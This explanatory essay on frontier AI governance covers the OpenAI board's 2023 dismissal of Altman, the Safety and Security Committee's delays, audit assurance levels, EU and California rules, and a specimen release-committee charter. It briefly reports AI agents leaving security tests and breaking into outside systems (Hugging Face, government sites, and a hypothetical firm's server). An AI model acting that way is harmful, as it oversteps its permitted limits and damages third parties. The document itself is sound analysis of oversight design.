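Microsoft made the staff's threat much easier to carry out. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that he had offered to create an AI project for Altman, Brockman and any employees who left, according to California Insider. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes a description of Nadella as "instrumental" in Altman's return and in choosing the new board. Investors including Thrive Capital also pressed for Altman's return. The Information reported that his removal had put at risk a Thrive-led share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

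The old board did win some concessions. Altman and Brockman came back without their board seats, D'Angelo kept his, and Altman accepted an investigation. Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation and chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, according to OpenAI (2023).

WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons, and that it had acted within its broad discretion in dismissing Altman. But it also found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without telling key stakeholders in advance, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Its main conclusions were that a breakdown in trust, not a safety dispute, led to the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

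The evidence behind these conclusions is hard to assess because OpenAI released no full written report. Taylor and Summers also owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back.

The later testimony mostly fits the summary. Toner said the dismissal had "no one single cause" and described a pattern of concerns about Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight, as Click2Houston (2026) reports. Altman spoke of "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and denied trying to deceive the board, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A board that can't trust its chief executive can't oversee safety well, even if no particular safety dispute led to the dismissal. The dismissal tested the board's power to remove a chief executive, but it didn't test a veto over a dangerous release.

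### Why the dismissal failed

The directors' main mistake was misjudging how other people would react to Altman's dismissal. According to WilmerHale, they expected it to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Poor information is another possible explanation, since some of the memo was second-hand and the directors had not investigated it properly, but Altman's return did not result from anyone disproving the memo.

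Another reason for the staff revolt at OpenAI is that the directors never explained their decision to fire Altman, partly to protect Murati as a source. Some employees would probably have accepted a fuller explanation. But Sutskever, who wrote the memo about Altman, knew the evidence as well as anyone and still signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return. He later testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reports. His change of sides suggests evidence alone would not have kept the staff on the board's side.

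Money may also have mattered, since employees who owned shares had good reason to want the sale to go ahead and to fear a collapse. That would help explain why almost 97% of the staff signed, but so would loyalty to Altman. People who agreed with the board may also have signed because they didn't want to stay at a company everyone else was leaving. We can't tell from the number of signatures how much each motive mattered.

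Dismissal may also have been too blunt a tool. Aghion and Tirole describe arrangements in which the executive can act without prior approval and the overseer can stop him afterwards, but stopping him has serious drawbacks. She then intervenes only if she expects the damage to outweigh them. Dismissing a chief executive is an extreme case, and a poor response to a series of individually minor misleading statements. A majority of the board could have taken the milder step of ordering an inquiry or requiring its own consent for releases. However, a slow inquiry would have given Altman time to make the problems disappear, as Sutskever feared he would.

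The staff's ability to leave probably mattered most. Aghion and Tirole leave an exit option out of their basic model because the overseer's decisions there never make the executive worse off than if he left. At OpenAI, Altman and most of the staff could move to Microsoft and continue much of their work there. The board had undisputed control of the legal organization, but much of the organization's value lay in people who could leave. Had they had nowhere to go, the dismissal might well have stood, despite the thin inquiry and the poor explanation.

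### The quieter record of delays

The SSC's record looks much better than the 2023 board's. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally asked for two delays and met no resistance. But a delay is a much smaller demand than a dismissal, because it is temporary and no one loses their job. Few people would resign over a launch that slips by a week. The SSC's success with delays is therefore compatible with the 2023 board's failure with a dismissal, and neither shows what would happen if the committee blocked an important model for months.

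OpenAI also slowed down several times in 2026 for reasons with no visible connection to the committee. In June, the US government asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported a pause in training in August, and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported another in September.

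OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a week after that second pause. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes the cancellation to concerns the company's researchers had raised and mentions no oversight body. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the cancellation "seemingly unilateral".

OpenAI may also have had practical reasons to go slowly. That September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing power, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company that can barely serve its existing customers loses less by postponing a launch. The SSC therefore can't be credited with every delay at OpenAI, since staff and government officials were responsible for some and the shortage may have contributed to others.

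### Measuring the effect of a veto

The number of vetoes a committee issues is a poor measure of its control. Suppose two companies each plan to release ten models, three of them dangerous. At one, executives expect the committee to refuse the dangerous models, so they fix all three before submitting them. At the other, the committee approves whatever it receives. Both committees have approved ten releases and vetoed none, but only the second company has released dangerous models.

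A committee that had blocked all three would look tougher than either, but the public would be no safer than with the company whose executives fixed the models in advance. Aghion and Tirole point out that measuring real authority by how often a superior overrules subordinates requires correcting for the proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal.

A committee may also hold back deliberately. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior can gain by building a reputation for intervening only in important matters, because subordinates will then keep taking initiative in other matters. They distinguish this restraint from rubber-stamping, but either could produce a long series of approvals.

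Comparing companies doesn't solve the problem, because companies choose which powers to grant. A careful company may give its committee a veto because it expects the veto to be used rarely, while a reckless one refuses. Companies whose committees have vetoes would then have better safety records even if the vetoes did nothing. OpenAI is a slightly better test because two attorneys general insisted on the SSC's terms, but by Kolter's account those terms largely confirmed powers the company had already granted.

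Comparing a company's plans before a review with what it did afterwards would provide better evidence. If a launch date moved the day after the committee asked about a missing test, and staff had not planned to run that test, the committee probably caused the delay. Over many releases, researchers could also compare launches that need the committee's consent with similar launches outside its remit. Comparing the years before and after a company grants the committee a veto would be less reliable, because newer models may be more dangerous and need longer delays anyway.

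Aghion and Tirole suggest some simpler signs, such as which side tends to benefit from decisions and whose favor people in the organization seek. If product managers start asking committee members for their views months before a launch, the committee probably has real influence. None of the frontier companies appears to have published records detailed enough for outsiders to check for such signs.

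### When a veto seems to bind

A veto is most likely to bind when staff can't act without the committee's recorded consent. That safeguard was missing when Microsoft used GPT-4 in India without a review. The committee also needs evidence it can check, early enough that a delay would still cause little disruption.

For an oversight committee's formal authority to become actual control, executives also have to find it easier to comply than to fight. They are more likely to comply if the committee asks for something specific, such as another two weeks of tests, and can explain why to the people who have to do the work. They are less likely to comply if shareholders can easily override the committee, or if the company can get what it wants by moving the model, the staff or the customers elsewhere.

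These conditions are tentative, since they rest on a few cases and a theory written for ordinary firms. By this standard, the SSC is stronger than the 2023 board in some ways. It can ask for something much milder than a dismissal, two state governments back its terms, and one of those governments can go to court to enforce them. But a court can't make researchers stay, so if the committee held back a flagship model for six months and a rival offered jobs to the whole team, its members could face much the same pressure as the directors did in 2023.

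### The case against vetoes

A committee that requires evidence will hold back some harmless products, as in the example above, where seven safe releases had to wait. Some of those products might have helped doctors or found security flaws. A delay can even make people less safe if the new model is better protected than the one they already use.

The power to block releases also makes a committee worth capturing. Executives have a reason to choose agreeable members and win over the others, and members who see the same managers every month may come to share their outlook. A captured committee gives the company an independent-looking endorsement for whatever it wants to release, and executives can share the blame with it if something goes wrong. Advisory panels face the same pressure, but a company gains less from capturing a panel it can ignore.

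The hardest objection to answer is that less careful rivals may not wait. If they release equally dangerous models while a careful company holds back, the public still faces the danger, and the careful company loses customers and influence. In September 2026 Altman discussed a voluntary safety pause with his staff and raised the possibility of coordinating it with rival labs, though Siddiqui notes that agreement may be difficult.

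This objection is strongest when a long delay would cost a company its place in a close race. It is weaker against a delay of a few weeks, and it barely applies when the danger comes from the company's own testing. If OpenAI had stopped its cybersecurity tests in early July 2026, its agents would not have broken into Hugging Face, whatever its competitors were doing.

Jackson objects to leaving such decisions to a private company at all. A public authority could make every developer in its jurisdiction wait, which would remove much of the worry about rivals there. A committee at one company can't do that, so before imposing a long delay, its members have to judge whether a less careful competitor would release something just as dangerous in the meantime.

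## Proposals for designing effective oversight bodies

A company that gives an oversight committee a veto still has to decide who sits on the committee, who funds it, and what happens when its members disagree. Researchers have proposed answers to most of these questions, but few have been tested in practice.

### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues sort the decisions into five groups: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources.

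"How to Design an AI Ethics Board" lists six possible responsibilities for such a board. It could advise the directors, oversee model releases and research publications, help assess risks, review how the company manages risk, interpret the company's ethics principles, or take reports from whistleblowers. The paper describes the decision to release or publish as one of the most important points at which to intervene. If the board helps assess risks, other teams may do less careful work because they expect it to catch their mistakes.

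The board can be legally internal or external to the company. Meta's Oversight Board is external and has two legal entities, a trust that holds the money and a company that contracts with the members. An external board could serve several AI companies, which would spread the cost and build expertise. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to agree to an external board because it would be independent.

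One proposal identifies the first appointments as the main concern about membership. In 2019 Google shut down an AI advisory council a week after announcing it, partly because employees had petitioned against two members. A separate committee with enough time and expertise could choose the first members, who would then choose their successors. The company should not be able to remove members because it dislikes their decisions.

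Decision-making rules affect whether an ethics board can act when something goes wrong. For example, a board that can meet only when the company asks it to can't respond to an emergency. If the board's decisions are binding, the contract should specify when the company may override them. One option is to require at least as large a majority of the company's directors as the ethics board reached, so that only a unanimous vote of the directors could overturn a unanimous refusal.

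Oversight bodies need money, information and outside expertise. Since management's reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' too negative, Schuett and colleagues advise boards to check important facts against several sources.

"How to Design an AI Ethics Board" doesn't recommend one combination of choices, arguing that the right design depends on the company. It leaves open who would oversee a powerful ethics board, though it suggests that a central organization could supervise several of them. It relies on general arguments and a handful of existing boards, and doesn't compare results under different designs. It also holds that most of a board's value depends on its members' ability and willingness to pursue its mission, which no charter can guarantee.

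### Audits with graded assurance

Later proposals mostly work out one part of the problem in more detail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses companies' checking of their own safety claims. It proposes that every audit state its level of assurance, so that readers know how far to trust it.

| Level | Length | What auditors could still miss | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
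|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| 2 | Months or longer | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | Sophisticated deception; weaknesses nobody in the industry knows about | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4 | Continuous | Very little, if it works as designed | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

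They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the US body that oversees auditors of listed companies.

It would be easy for an oversight body to adopt another of their ideas, that an audit should state its assumptions and its conclusions should lapse when those assumptions stop being true. For example, if a committee clears a model that can only write text and the company then lets it spend customers' money, the audit should no longer count.

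The evidence for graded audits comes mainly from other industries, such as finance and product testing. Early pilots show that AI companies can accommodate the first level of audit, but not that audits prevent harm. Several of the proposal's authors work for organizations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in its success. They are, however, unusually specific about what a weak audit can't detect.

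### Risk committees and risk officers

Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had managers whose job is to challenge risky decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 12 AI companies had promised anything similar. It scored each company's published framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. The table shows five of these criteria.

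| Commitment | Highest score | Companies scoring 10% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | 8 |
| Risk committee of managers | G42, 90% | 10 |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | 9 |
| Risk oversight by a board committee | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | 9 |
| Oversight body outside the board | Anthropic, 75% | 11 |

The median company scored 20% on risk governance overall. A company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 75%, so most could improve a great deal without devising new commitments.

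The scores measure what companies promised, which may differ from what they do. OpenAI scored 90% for the powers its Preparedness Framework gives the Safety and Security Committee, but outsiders still don't know whether the committee heard about the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face break-in.

A job title can also obscure a conflict between two roles. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was meant to make risky decisions or to challenge them, and no one can independently challenge their own decisions.

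### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, worry that mission-protecting trusts and nonprofits will set back their own cause as well as harm investors. Most critics of these bodies worry instead that the bodies will give in to investors.

They argue that this happened at Ben & Jerry's. Its board wanted to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory, but in 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling there permanently. They see the same pattern in the OpenAI directors' failed dismissal of Sam Altman, after which some of the company's most safety-minded researchers left and founded possible competitors. As a remedy, they propose a kill switch for investors.

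Foundations also control successful companies such as Hershey and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, but Fried and Reiter think these examples offer AI investors little reassurance. Those foundations need the companies' profits to pay for their charitable work, so they rarely have reason to sacrifice profit. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, might have to stop a profitable project to fulfil its mission.

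The paper identifies only three companies whose guardians can override investors in pursuit of a conflicting mission, and two of them had a crisis. This shows that the risk is real, but not how common it is. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.) The paper predicts that investors will leave the guardians alone when humanity is truly in danger. But investors would have to recognize the danger in time, while experts were probably still arguing about it and delay was costing money.

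### Publishing the terms

Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to publish the terms of the SSC's powers, because outsiders can't judge those powers without seeing the terms.

Fried and Reiter found a clause in Anthropic's charter, in the version in force before the listing, under which some decisions might need the votes of 61% of the directors unless one particular investor-elected director agreed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's four directors, who are 57% of the board, could not have passed those decisions alone. A separate agreement with investors listed the decisions, but it was not public, so outsiders could not tell from the charter whether the clause covered minor financial matters or most of what the board does.

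This is evidence that publication helps outsiders find weaknesses, but not that it makes a committee more effective. Still, publication has few drawbacks. A company may need to redact some security details from its records, but a clause about who must consent to a release is unlikely to help an attacker.

### What European and Californian rules require

The European Union has turned some of these ideas into rules for companies that sign its code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to describe in their safety frameworks who is responsible for assessing and reducing the most serious risks.

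The code's eighth commitment covers how companies assign these responsibilities. A company can meet it by giving oversight to a board committee or another suitable independent body, and by making executives responsible for managing the risks. It also needs an executive who doesn't run research or product development, such as a chief risk officer, to support and monitor that work. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, has to check that the whole system works. The people with these responsibilities must get suitable staff, money, information and computing power.

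METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might write this into a policy, with sections on responsibilities, resources and risk culture. The code does not require the oversight committee to have the power to stop a release, so a company could comply with a committee that only reviews reports.

Companies that sign must also explain how and why they change their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments between February and August 2025 without a clear justification. Requiring an explanation would make such changes harder to miss, though a company could still weaken its commitments.

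The Commission gained its enforcement powers, including the power to demand information and recall models, only on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). So there has been little time to see whether the rules change how companies are run.

According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance. The law doesn't require a particular governance structure, so a company could comply by writing that its chief executive makes every release decision after hearing from an advisory panel.

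A company can lose up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise as little as possible. For example, a commitment that "the committee reviews major releases" is much harder to violate than one that "no release goes ahead without the committee's written consent."

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. One would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Later amendments lowered the maximum fine from $10 million and kept risk assessments of internally used models out of public view, according to a California Legislature analysis. Developers instead send the state confidential summaries of those assessments.

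### A specimen charter

Suppose a developer wants a committee that can hold back unsafe models. A first draft of its charter might read as follows.

> The Release Committee has five members, none of whom works for the company. It reviews every public release of a model and every decision to let staff use a new model widely. The company needs written consent from three members before it can proceed. It must send the committee its safety evidence at least 14 days before the planned date, and must report within 48 hours if a model under test reaches a system outside the test. Members may read any safety record and question any employee in private. The committee hires its own staff of four and controls a budget that the company pays two years in advance. It publishes each decision, with the vote and any dissent, within 30 days. The board of directors may override a refusal by a two-thirds vote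 if it first publishes its reasons.

The company plans to release a model on 1 June and sends its evidence on 15 May. It doesn't know that on 3 March, agents running on the model left a security test and broke into another firm's server. Nobody had turned on monitoring for that test. On 27 May an engineer finds traces of the break-in while sorting old logs, and the company reports it to the committee two days later.

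If the committee has not yet voted, the requirement for consent is the most important clause. It lets members withhold consent while they find out what happened, without having to prove within three days that the model is dangerous. With only a veto, they would have to agree to block the release before they understood the incident.

The extra time also makes the staff useful. If the test left 2,000 logs and each takes half an hour to read, four people working eight hours a day would need about 31 working days to read them all, so they couldn't finish before 1 June. Without its own staff, the committee would probably have to accept the company's summary.

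If the committee consented on 25 May, however, the charter gives it no way to withdraw that consent, so the release can go ahead unless the company stops it voluntarily. To fix this, the charter should make consent lapse when important new evidence appears, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audits.

The 48-hour rule also doesn't specify when the 48 hours begin. If they begin with the break-in, the company broke the rule before anyone knew there was something to report. If they begin when the company confirms the break-in, a manager who wants to launch on time can put off the investigation until June. They should begin when any employee first has reason to suspect an incident.

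The right to question employees lets members of an oversight body hear directly from engineers. The right to read records is less reliable, because the company could have deleted the relevant logs under an ordinary storage policy. The body's charter should require the company to keep test records for at least a year.

The committee's remit is a more serious weakness. The committee can withhold the model from release, but the harm occurred during testing, which the charter doesn't cover. The company could run the same test on its next model the following day. The charter should also require the committee's consent before staff resume testing after an incident. Even with that power, the committee could not have prevented the first break-in, which depended on whether someone turned on the monitoring.

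The publication clause covers only the committee's decisions, which might come weeks after the agents entered the other firm's server and might not mention that firm. The company should have a separate duty to warn anyone its models have harmed.

On a board of seven, an override would need five votes, but if three of the directors are executives, they need only two of the four outsiders to join them. The charter also doesn't specify who can amend it. If an ordinary majority can, four directors could delete the consent rule, which is easier than overriding a single refusal. Changes to the charter should need the committee's agreement or involve someone outside the company, just as changes to the SSC's authority involve California's attorney general.

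### Binding or advisory, inside or outside

Schuett and colleagues think that boards with binding powers are probably more effective than advisory ones, but they expect many companies to refuse to create them. The law may also limit how much power a company can give such a board.

Fried and Reiter's cases are a warning about binding powers, but neither involved a short product delay, which does much less damage if mistaken. This is a reason to give an oversight body binding powers over a short list of decisions that the company can reverse, and an advisory role on everything else.

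People also disagree about whether the body should be inside the company, where it would have better information, or outside it, where it would be more independent. The European code allows either a board committee or an independent body. The specimen charter is meant to provide some of both advantages by giving outsiders their own staff and a right to question employees.

An external body that served several companies could also notice if one developer's tests were much weaker than another's. But rivals would worry about leaks, and a mistake by the shared body could affect all of them at once.

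### Voluntary bodies and regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that private bodies are more likely than a central regulator to succeed in the near term. Companies may share safety information more freely with a neutral organization than with an agency that could use it against them. Philanthropists could pay for such a body. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already helps companies exchange information.

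Fried and Reiter are much less hopeful about voluntary oversight. They advise regulators not to expect most companies to install strong guardians, particularly ones that investors can't remove. If only one or two companies have them, the others can pursue any profitable projects the guardians turn down.

Regulators can be understaffed. The experts who led the drafting of the European safety chapter praised the staff of the EU's AI Office but warned that there were too few of them. Urgent deadlines left nobody assigned to follow developments in frontier AI. The experts backed a call to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. A regulator that can't keep up with the companies would depend on their reports, much as a part-time committee does.

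Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's approach as a middle course that starts with transparency and builds evidence for later regulation. This is sensible if companies disclose enough to learn from, but because the law's summaries are confidential, the public will learn little from them about internal deployment, where some of the most serious incidents have occurred.

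A regulator could strengthen a company's own committee instead of replacing it. OpenAI created the SSC voluntarily, and two attorneys general later made its powers harder to remove. A law could do the same across the industry by requiring every large developer to have a committee and get its consent for specified decisions. The committee would still judge each model, while the regulator would check that the company had asked for consent and given the committee the evidence. An understaffed agency might manage this because it is less work than evaluating every model.
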